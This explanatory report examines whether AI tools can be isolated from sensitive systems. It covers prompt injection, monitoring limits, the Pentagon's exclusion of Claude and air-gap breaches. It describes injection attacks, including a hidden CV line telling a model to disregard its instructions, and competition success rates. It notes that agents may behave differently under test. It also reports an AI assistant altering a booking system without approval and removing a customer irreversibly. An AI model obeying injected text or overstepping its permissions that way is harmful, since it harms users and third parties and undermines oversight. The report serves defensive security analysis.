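# Can AI tools be isolated from sensitive systems in shared environments?

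## What isolation means and how it can be checked

In computer security, isolation means keeping one program, machine or network from reading or changing what belongs to another. Governments, companies and laboratories increasingly require it for AI tools, which often have to work on the same machines as data they must not access.

Suppose an office laptop has a confidential file on its disk, such as a list of planned redundancies, as well as an AI assistant and a web browser, all under one employee's account. The employer forbids the assistant from accessing the file, but the assistant typically runs with the employee's permissions, so it can open the file if the employee can. If the employee also has the list open in a browser tab, from the company's cloud storage, an assistant that can see the browser can read the list there without accessing the disk.

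The employer's rule is an *isolation requirement*, which says that a given tool must not read from, write to or influence a given system. The *boundary* is the set of points where somebody intends to enforce the requirement. On the laptop, these might include the file's permissions and the assistant's settings. A *shared environment* is any setting where the tool and the sensitive system share some hardware, networks, accounts, software or people. On the laptop, they share nearly all of these. The browser tab is a *transitive path*, a route to the forbidden system through a service the assistant is allowed to use. A boundary drawn only around the file would leave this path open.

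### Confidentiality and integrity

"Must not touch" requires both *confidentiality*, meaning that nothing in the file leaks out through the assistant, and *integrity*, meaning that nothing untrusted changes the file or influences what happens to it. The *information security* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary quotes US federal law, in which confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction".

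Both ideas have exact definitions, which MIT's course notes *Isolation* (2023) give roughly as follows. A is the state of a program that might misbehave, and V is the state of the system that needs protection. Integrity holds if running the program always turns the pair (A, V) into (A′, V), so the program can change its own state but not V. Confidentiality holds if the program, run from two starting points that differ only in V, always ends in the same state A′, which means no information about V has reached it. On the laptop, the assistant would have to end up in the same state whether the list named Jones or Smith.

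These are the weak versions, because V does not run while the program runs. In the strong version, called *non-interference*, the two take turns running, and each must end up exactly as it would have if the other had never run. The course staff say this is almost impossible when the two share memory or processor time, since one can usually detect the other's use of them (a covert channel). Most working systems, including Linux, provide weaker isolation.

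A tool can meet one demand and fail the other. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on securing AI assistants that act for their users, describes a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them. An assistant working unsupervised might include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco, which would leak them without changing any record.

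The opposite failure occurred in Australia in August 2026. According to a summary by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym-booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. This harm did not depend on any confidential information leaking. Conversely, giving the laptop assistant read-only access to an employer's redundancy list prevents it from altering the list but does not keep the contents secret.

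### Four kinds of separation

The most thorough way to keep the assistant from the file is to put the file on a different computer with no network connection, called an air gap. MIT's notes treat this as the ideal that other methods imitate. It is too expensive for most purposes, and the people who use it have a great deal to lose, such as those who protect classified government data.

Separation by software tries to get the same effect on one machine. For instance, a virtual machine is a program that behaves like a whole computer, so software running inside it appears to have the hardware to itself. The designer has to identify all of each side's state and every operation that can reach it, then confine those operations to their own side. Any operation the designer misses leaves a gap in the separation. In a control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-49*, NIST rates hardware-enforced separation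 of security domains (groups of systems and data under one security policy) as stronger than software-enforced separation.

Permissions leave the tool and the file in the same environment and rely on an access check to decide who can open the file. The check is only as good as the identities it works with. On the laptop, the assistant uses the employee's account, which is allowed to open the file, so the check admits the assistant even though it is working correctly. A separate account for the assistant would help until the employee shares the file with it, or gives an outside application access to the employee's account without sharing the password (an OAuth grant).

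An employer can also have a written rule, in a staff handbook or a contract, that people must not give the file to the assistant. The rule works only if people follow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, lists the "human weak link" among its basic security concerns: users approve permission requests they do not understand, administrators set policies too loosely, and developers introduce bugs into the code that does the checking. The paper argues that designers of technical controls should expect these mistakes. That warning applies even more where there is no technical control. Many employers who believe they have isolated an AI tool probably have only a rule of this kind and a few permissions, on shared hardware.

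### Agents and prompt injection

All four methods are older than AI assistants. They suit programs whose behaviour somebody fixed in advance, unlike that of an *agent*, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model calling tools in a loop. When the model, usually a large language model (LLM), produces text requesting a mailbox search, ordinary software around it runs the search and adds the results to the model's *context*, the accumulated text it works from. The model then produces the next request. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a file, the agent may carry out a search, several retrievals and a write to disk in a sequence that nobody programmed.

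The context holds the user's request together with the emails, web pages and contents of any file the agent has opened. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where an AI follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

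Databases once had a similar weakness, when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that no such fix exists for an LLM, because the model only ever predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Training and special markers make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely. In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a conference talk in which Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

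Forbidding an agent to follow any instructions it finds in the material it reads would severely limit what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a new tool by reading the tool's documentation, which consists of instructions.

The old boundaries ran between machines, programs or accounts. Once the assistant on the laptop has opened both the redundancy list and a stranger's web page, the two are part of a single text inside a single program, and nothing enforces a boundary between them. The right permissions also depend on the task, so an administrator can't set them in advance. To comment on one item in a project tracker, an agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, it needs only read access. It is also hard to write rules for an agent that works a browser through clicks and keystrokes, since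 a click that publishes a document looks much like a click that closes a window.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore places the boundary outside the model, at the points where the agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or saves anything for later. It treats the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Microsoft's similar rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do by mistake or at an attacker's prompting. Isolation should therefore be judged by everything the agent could reach, since good behaviour in normal use is weak evidence of it.

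### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the employer now claims that the assistant cannot access the file. Security engineers call the evidence for such a claim *assurance*. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes assurance as grounds for confidence that a protection is in place and strong enough. The evidence can come from inspecting the configuration, testing, mathematical proof, or monitoring the system in use.

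**Inspection** means reading the settings, permission lists, network rules and sometimes the code. It takes little effort and would quickly reveal the laptop's problem. But it mostly shows what somebody has configured, so an inspector can confirm that controls are in place and still be wrong about whether they achieve the desired outcome. The draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warned assessors against checklists and simple pass/fail results. According to NIST's announcement, the finished guide has procedures for checking whether controls are in place, whether they meet their stated objectives, and whether they achieve the desired outcome.

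A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how an inspection can miss a problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one ordinary network command. An injected instruction could use that command to send secrets off the machine. Any inspector could have read the exemption, but only one who knew what else the command could do would have objected. Inspection results can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of systems that check permissions once at start-up and then rely on the old result.

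**Testing** means trying to break the separation. A successful attempt proves that a path across the boundary exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that no path does. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1972, when he observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception when the possible inputs are finite, because a tester can then try them all. For example, a script can check whether each of ten accounts can open each of fifty files by trying all 500 combinations. An AI agent can't be tested exhaustively in this way because its input can be any text.

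*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public set of results on indirect prompt injection, from a competition to attack 13 models from late 2025. The 464 participants planted text in emails, files and web pages. In most of the 41 scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

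At the low figure, a modest test can miss that an agent is vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, a tester who made 100 attempts would see no successes about 61% of the time, and might well report the agent secure. Even a long test may not find every successful attack, since successes in the competition kept arriving at a roughly constant rate throughout. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed.

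The organisers have since repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Running many test attacks does not guarantee broad coverage. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that a large set of test attacks may be the same attack repeated. Agents may also behave differently during a test, a possibility that the five countries take seriously in their guidance.

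**Mathematical proof** can cover every input, including those no tester would think of. The prover writes an exact description of the system and an exact statement of the property, such as non-interference, then shows that the system as described has the property. The proof applies only to that description. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its guarantees on three conditions: the policy is right, the enforcing parts work correctly, and every relevant action passes through them. The first condition may be the hardest to meet, since no formal language has a ready-made definition of "sensitive". On the laptop, an operating system with perfectly proven access checks would still open the redundancy list for the assistant, because its policy allows the assistant to read that file.

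Christodorescu and colleagues currently see no way to prove that an LLM will enforce a policy every time. If a check works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. Proofs about agents therefore cover only the ordinary software around the model.

**Monitoring** means recording what the system does in use and checking for signs of trouble. It is the only one of the four that covers the system as it runs, including after updates and settings changes that earlier checks could not have covered. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will usually need several tries. But monitoring often detects a leak only after it has happened, and only if the leak passed a point where activity was being recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that an agent's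 tools may operate outside the monitored area, and that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate. If the assistant on the laptop opens the redundancy list, for example, the system log may show only that the employee's account opened it, which is routine.

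## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from defence contracts

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, told its contractors to stop using Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The order could be read as requiring contractors to drop Anthropic altogether, or as letting them use Claude for civilian customers as long as they kept it out of their defence work. Under the second reading, contractors would have to isolate Claude within companies where the same people, laptops and code often serve both kinds of customer.

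### How the dispute arose

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account and sets out the facts that neither side disputes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. The usage policy for that work always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other things.

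In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Department held that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Department's side, made the same case more mildly. His *AFPI Responds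 to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) points to the uncertainty for commanders when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal letters were dated 3 March. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first for an American company.

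Michael's written justification was mainly about integrity. He argued that a hostile supplier might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot see the Department's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has it running. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin was unpersuaded, because many software suppliers could do the same and nothing in the record explained why the Department's own testing of each new model would miss the tampering. The concern has some basis, since testing can't rule out a hidden flaw, but it applies to every supplier of large AI models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

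Anthropic's two restrictions were just as hard to check. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used Claude.

### What the two statutes cover

The Department relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, which include computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exclusion must address the risk that an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to committees of Congress. Lin noted that the section does not let the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies' work or make every defence contractor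 stop dealing with it.

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown reported that the Department's letter under this act applied only to the Department's own purchases but covered a wider range of products. These include information technology in general, the processing of certain sensitive information on contractors' systems, and software or services with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

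Section 3252 and the 2018 act may treat everyday uses of an AI tool differently. Suppose an engineer working on a radar contract uses Claude to tidy up a test script. The regulations under section 3252 cover items bought for inclusion in a national security system and exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", so they probably don't cover this use. It is less clear that the 2018 act excludes it, because that act's wording includes incidental technology.

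### No business with Anthropic, or no Claude in defence work

Hegseth's post of 27 February went far beyond either statute. It immediately barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under those terms, a firm that sold boots to the army could not have bought its accounts department a Claude subscription.

The letters that followed were narrower. Mayer Brown concluded that the contract clauses behind the letters apply only to the performance of covered defence contracts, and leave a contractor free to use Claude elsewhere and to do business with Anthropic. Anthropic took the same view, with Amodei arguing in a public statement on 5 March that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Microsoft, which offers Claude in some of its products, said its lawyers had reached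 the same conclusion, and that it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Department and working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

The Department was less clear. On 5 March its Chief Information Officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days, and extended the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defence companies. That sounds like the narrow reading, applied to every defence contract. In court, the government conceded that the ban on all commercial activity had no basis in statute and did not defend it, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August. Earlier in the case, the government's lawyers had refused the court's request to accept an injunction against that part of the order, and told the judge that the Department would "take action as needed". Lin added that the Department could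 enforce the ban quietly, by choosing not to award contracts to firms that ignored it.

A contractor could show fairly easily that it had obeyed the broad ban by closing its Anthropic accounts, blocking Anthropic's services on its network and opening its payment records to an auditor. It would not need to maintain a boundary inside the firm, because Claude would be gone, except for any copies running inside other vendors' products.

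Under the narrow reading, contractors can keep using Claude for other work. An engineer might use it on an airline's booking system in the morning and then, on the same laptop, work on an air force contract from which Claude is barred. The exclusion applies to only one of these projects, and a computer has no built-in way to identify which project a given question to Claude is for.

### Where the lawsuits stand

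Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the 2018 act have to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, though the Department remains free to buy AI from another company.

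Her judgment did not affect the designation under the 2018 act. About a week later Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed with the Department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

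The two statutes define the risk in similar words, but the 2018 act ends its list with "otherwise manipulate" where section 3252 has "otherwise subvert". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade body that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that this difference mattered greatly to the decision. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the same list as describing deceptive acts by people with hostile aims.

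The ruling's scope is the important part for contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of a risk in the integration of Claude into the Department's information systems "by the Department or its contractors". Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work, which is close to the narrow reading.

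Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of the court record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On the latest published record, the exclusion under the 2018 act is in force going into December 2026, and contractors still have to comply with that act, which has the wider definition of covered products.

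### What a contractor would have to establish

That law applies to contractors through a standard contract clause, Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.204-30. Mayer Brown set out the duties in March. A contractor must check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If an order might affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the excluded product to the government or used it in performing the contract. If it did, it must report this within three business days and report what it is doing about it within ten. It can also ask for a waiver.

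The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information that the company already has, and says it need not include an internal or outside audit. Under a companion provision, a company that bids is stating that it has made such an inquiry and does not propose to use anything excluded. A contractor can therefore meet the legal standard without testing whether Claude is absent from its defence work. To know that, it would have to establish several facts that are harder to find out.

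A contractor would need to know everywhere its staff use Claude. Mayer Brown advised contractors to draw up an inventory covering all their government work, including contracts without the relevant clauses, because customers would ask. Licences and expense claims are a natural place to start, but they will miss an employee who uses a personal account. Network controls can catch some of this use. When Trump's order came out, the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks to keep all its users away from Anthropic's tools. Such a block stops traffic to Anthropic's own services, but customers can also reach Claude through large cloud providers, and those connections may look like any other use of the provider. Even a complete log would usually show when an engineer used Claude but not which contract the question was for.

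A contractor would also need to know which of the other products it uses contain Claude. A code editor, a customer service system or an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot may send requests to another company's model, and the vendor may change models without the customer noticing. The contractor has to ask each vendor and generally trust the answer. Government departments had the same difficulty. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies" on Claude, which suggests that it did not yet have a full list of them.

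Code already written with Claude's help is even harder to exclude. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" where Anthropic-assisted work was already part of their products. Finished code has no reliable mark of its origin. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has by default added a line crediting Claude to the changes it records, but users can turn this off, and code pasted from a chat window has no such line. It is also unclear what should count as Anthropic-assisted. Claude may have written a function that a programmer later rewrote, or found a bug that a programmer then fixed by hand. In the second case, Claude influenced the product even though none of its text is there. A company could trace this only if it had kept records from the start, and few had reason to.

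Finally, the clause passes down to all subcontractors. A prime contractor has to know the same things about firms whose networks it cannot inspect, and about those firms' own suppliers. In practice, it collects statements from its direct subcontractors, who rely on statements from their own suppliers.

All this gives companies a reason to drop the tool completely, whatever the law requires. Lin's order records that before her first injunction many defence contractors were already looking to end their reliance on Claude. One Anthropic partner had replaced it with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Some of this is surely fear of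 offending a large customer, but it is also much easier for a company to show that it does not have Claude than to show that it never used Claude on a particular contract.

### The older rules for controlled information

Defence contractors already have to keep *controlled unclassified information* separate inside their own firms. This is material that is not secret but that the government requires its holders to protect, such as many technical drawings of military equipment. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists the protections, and the version used for defence contracts has 110 requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, checks that contractors meet them. The Department began writing it into contracts in November 2025.

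Many companies confine the controlled information to an *enclave*, a separate set of systems, to avoid applying 110 requirements to every computer they own. Under the CMMC rule, the contractor then sorts its equipment into categories. Systems that handle the information, and those that protect them, are in scope for assessment. Equipment is out of scope if it cannot handle the information and is physically or logically separate from the systems that do.

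A category called *contractor risk managed assets* falls between these. It covers equipment that could handle the information but that the contractor's policies forbid from doing so. The assessor mostly reads the contractor's written security plan for this equipment, and makes a limited check if the plan raises questions. An office AI assistant that could open the controlled drawings but is instructed not to is in much the same position, since the evidence for its separation is largely a written description of it.

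The rule makes an exception for virtual desktops, where an employee's laptop displays a desktop that runs on a server inside the enclave. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives the image of the screen. If the contractor has configured the software so that nothing else passes between the laptop and the server, the laptop counts as out of scope, even though it displays controlled information.

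This saves a great deal of money and works well against the risk that files will end up on an unprotected laptop. But it assumes that the laptop only displays the image. A program on the laptop that records the screen can read whatever the employee can read. In 2026 that program might well be an AI assistant that takes screenshots to help with the user's work. Because the laptop is out of scope, the assessment need not examine what is running on it. Copying text between the two windows is a related weakness, but the exception requires the contractor to block it.

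The contract determines who checks compliance. At the first level of CMMC, which covers less sensitive information, contractors assess themselves. The second level covers most controlled information and requires an assessment every three years, by the contractor on some contracts and by an accredited private assessor on others. A senior company official must also confirm compliance each year. At the third level, the Department's own assessors do the work. Outside assessment is a real improvement on self-assessment, but the assessor still starts from the boundary that the contractor has drawn.

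A contractor's enclave cannot by itself show that Claude plays no part in its defence work. A firm can block AI services inside an enclave much more easily than across a whole company, but the enclave is designed to stop information getting out, and excluding Claude depends on controlling what gets in. An engineer can ask Claude a general question in a window on the laptop, read the answer and type it into the virtual desktop. This complies with CMMC because no controlled information has left the enclave and only typing, which the exception expressly allows, has crossed the boundary, but Claude has still contributed to the defence contract.

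The information rules also permit tools from any maker, provided that they protect the data. In June 2025, nine months before the designation, the government authorised Claude to handle controlled unclassified information on its cloud systems. An assessor applying those rules would have had no reason to look for Claude.

### What a signature adds

A signed statement that a company did not use Claude is weak evidence, because a careful firm and a careless one can sign the same words. Its main value comes from the penalty for signing falsely. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so refusing to check is no defence. An honest mistake after a reasonable search is not enough for liability.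 If Claude was running unnoticed inside a vendor's product, the statement would be false, but there might be no one who is liable.

The act also gives insiders who report fraud a share of what the government recovers. This may be the most effective check available, because a colleague at the next desk can see which window an engineer is typing in.

A case under the older rules shows how a company's claim of compliance can be checked. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its compliance with NIST's requirements, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, some months after the government had subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had started. The consultant could find the error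 because the requirements are published, so a second person could score the company against the same list. Nobody has published such a list for showing that a company kept Claude out of a contract.

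## Air-gapped networks and how they have been breached

A contractor that wanted to keep Claude away from its defence work could do that work on computers with no connection to outside networks. Cybersecurity Help's *North Korean hackers deploy Ruby Jumper toolkit to breach air-gapped systems* describes such air gaps as common in military, research and critical infrastructure settings. Most AI assistants run on servers owned by their makers or a cloud provider, so an engineer can't send them a question from an air-gapped computer. An assistant on the engineer's ordinary laptop also can't open a file on the isolated machine.

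An air gap removes only the network connection. The isolated computers still need software updates, and their users need documents from outside and usually have to send results to somebody. Data can cross only on a physical device such as a USB drive or an external hard disk, according to Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*. The two sides still share that device and the people who carry it, and users on the isolated side have to trust whoever supplied the files.

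People also use the term loosely. The Ruby Jumper article from Cybersecurity Help applies it to computers that are "physically or logically isolated". Physical isolation means no cable or wireless link, while logical isolation can mean that a link exists but software blocks the traffic. The latter is not an air gap in the strict sense, and its protection depends on the software's settings. An organisation that calls its system air-gapped may mean either kind of isolation.

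### Seventeen malware frameworks

The main historical evidence on how attackers cross air gaps comes from ESET (2021), a Slovak antivirus company. ESET reviewed every publicly known *framework*, or set of malicious programs working together, built to attack air-gapped networks, and counted 17 produced over about 15 years. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Their purpose was espionage, though at least one also carried out sabotage.

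Attackers operated most of the frameworks remotely. They infected an internet-connected computer, then waited for an employee to carry a drive between that computer and the isolated network. The employee may not have broken any rule, since moving files on a drive was often the approved way to get work done. In a few cases, the attack involved no connected computer, and the evidence pointed to a collaborator on site who handled the drive deliberately.

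Researchers have shown in laboratories that isolated computers can leak data through signals such as sound or radio emissions, but ESET found no confirmed use of these methods in any publicly disclosed attack. It advised defenders to deal with USB drives first.

The count depends on ESET's definition, which its researchers debated. ESET counted only malware that gives an isolated system a hidden, offline channel to the attacker, either two-way or outbound only. This excludes malware that crosses the gap and does damage without reporting back. It also excludes an employee who copies secret files by hand, and a supplier who delivers a tampered update, unless the update sets up such a channel. These omissions matter because an isolation requirement covers integrity as well as confidentiality.

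A larger problem is that ESET could include only attacks that somebody had found and made public. Antivirus companies discover much new malware from reports that their products send from customers' computers. Air-gapped computers send no such reports, which ESET acknowledged as a significant blind spot. It knew of three of the 17 frameworks only from Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. According to the documents, the three were in use at times between 2013 and 2016, but ESET had never found a copy of any of them. There are probably other frameworks that have never been made public.

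The same limited visibility weakens the finding that every framework used USB drives and Windows. Researchers mostly see the connected side of an attack, so ESET would be much less likely to list a method that left no trace there. The pattern is still plausible, because USB drives and Windows are both common in offices.

Researchers exposed four of the frameworks in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek took this as proof that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems. That may be true, but the cluster could equally reflect better detection or chance, since ESET's timeline shows that several frameworks had been active for years before anyone reported them.

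An air gap still makes an attacker's work much harder. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what to steal. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, which had to wait until somebody moved a drive. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, said an air gap adds protection but "is not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor employee habits.

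Air-gapped systems are outdated partly because of the air gap. In the decade before the study, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws connected with a single Windows feature that air-gap malware has often abused. An ordinary office computer receives such fixes automatically, but an isolated one stays vulnerable until somebody carries them across, and each delivery could also bring in malware.

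### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Researchers have since reported further attacks that rely on removable drives. An espionage group they call GoldenJackal targets governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. Nobody has firmly established who runs it, but SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia.

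GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021, according to Security Boulevard's *GoldenJackal Targets Embassies, Steals Data from Air-Gapped Systems* (2024). It also attacked a government organisation in a European Union country, and Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* dates those attacks from May 2022 to March 2024. By then the group had moved on to a second set of tools, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). The group probably would not have developed a second set if the first had achieved nothing, though this is only a guess.

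ESET discovered both attacks. In 2022 it found tools that it could not connect to any known group, apparently the ones used against the government organisation, and it traced the group back to the embassy, which the group had first attacked more than two years earlier. The attack on the government organisation was at most about eight months old when ESET found the tools, but it continued until March 2024. ESET published its findings in October 2024, five years after the first embassy attack, so a search of the public record in 2021 would have found no sign that the embassy's air gap had failed.

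Much less is known about the most recent case. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the US security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and named Ruby Jumper. Zscaler attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by the North Korean state. The malware used removable media to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back, and it could also record keystrokes, sound and video.

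Park does not name a victim or give a start date, so it is unknown how long the campaign lasted or how long it took to discover. The only clue to the target is the attackers' decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Park infers that the intended reader was interested in North Korean views. That gives little idea of which isolated network the attackers wanted to reach, or whether they reached one.

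The GoldenJackal evidence has a milder form of the same weakness. Help Net Security used the word "breaches" in its headline, but its article describes the embassy's isolated systems as targeted and the later tools as capable of targeting such systems. A security company can analyze a malicious program and establish that someone built it to cross an air gap, but it generally needs the victim's help to find out what the program took. Embassies rarely publish such information.

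### The reported break-in to US classified systems

In June 2026 a report spread that Claude Mythos, an AI model, had broken into most of the US government's classified systems within hours. Anthropic had declined to release the model to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was among the organisations using it.

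Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command (Associated Press, in WGAU, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

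*The Economist* printed the remark on 14 June. It went viral about a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, and some people took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, responded that it "would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi later said that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. By this account, Rudd did contrast hours with weeks, but he was talking about an authorised security test of internal networks.

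On 23 June an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, but many are hard to use or lead nowhere valuable. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, noted that the agencies were testing their own systems and that nobody had claimed an outside intrusion or a real compromise.

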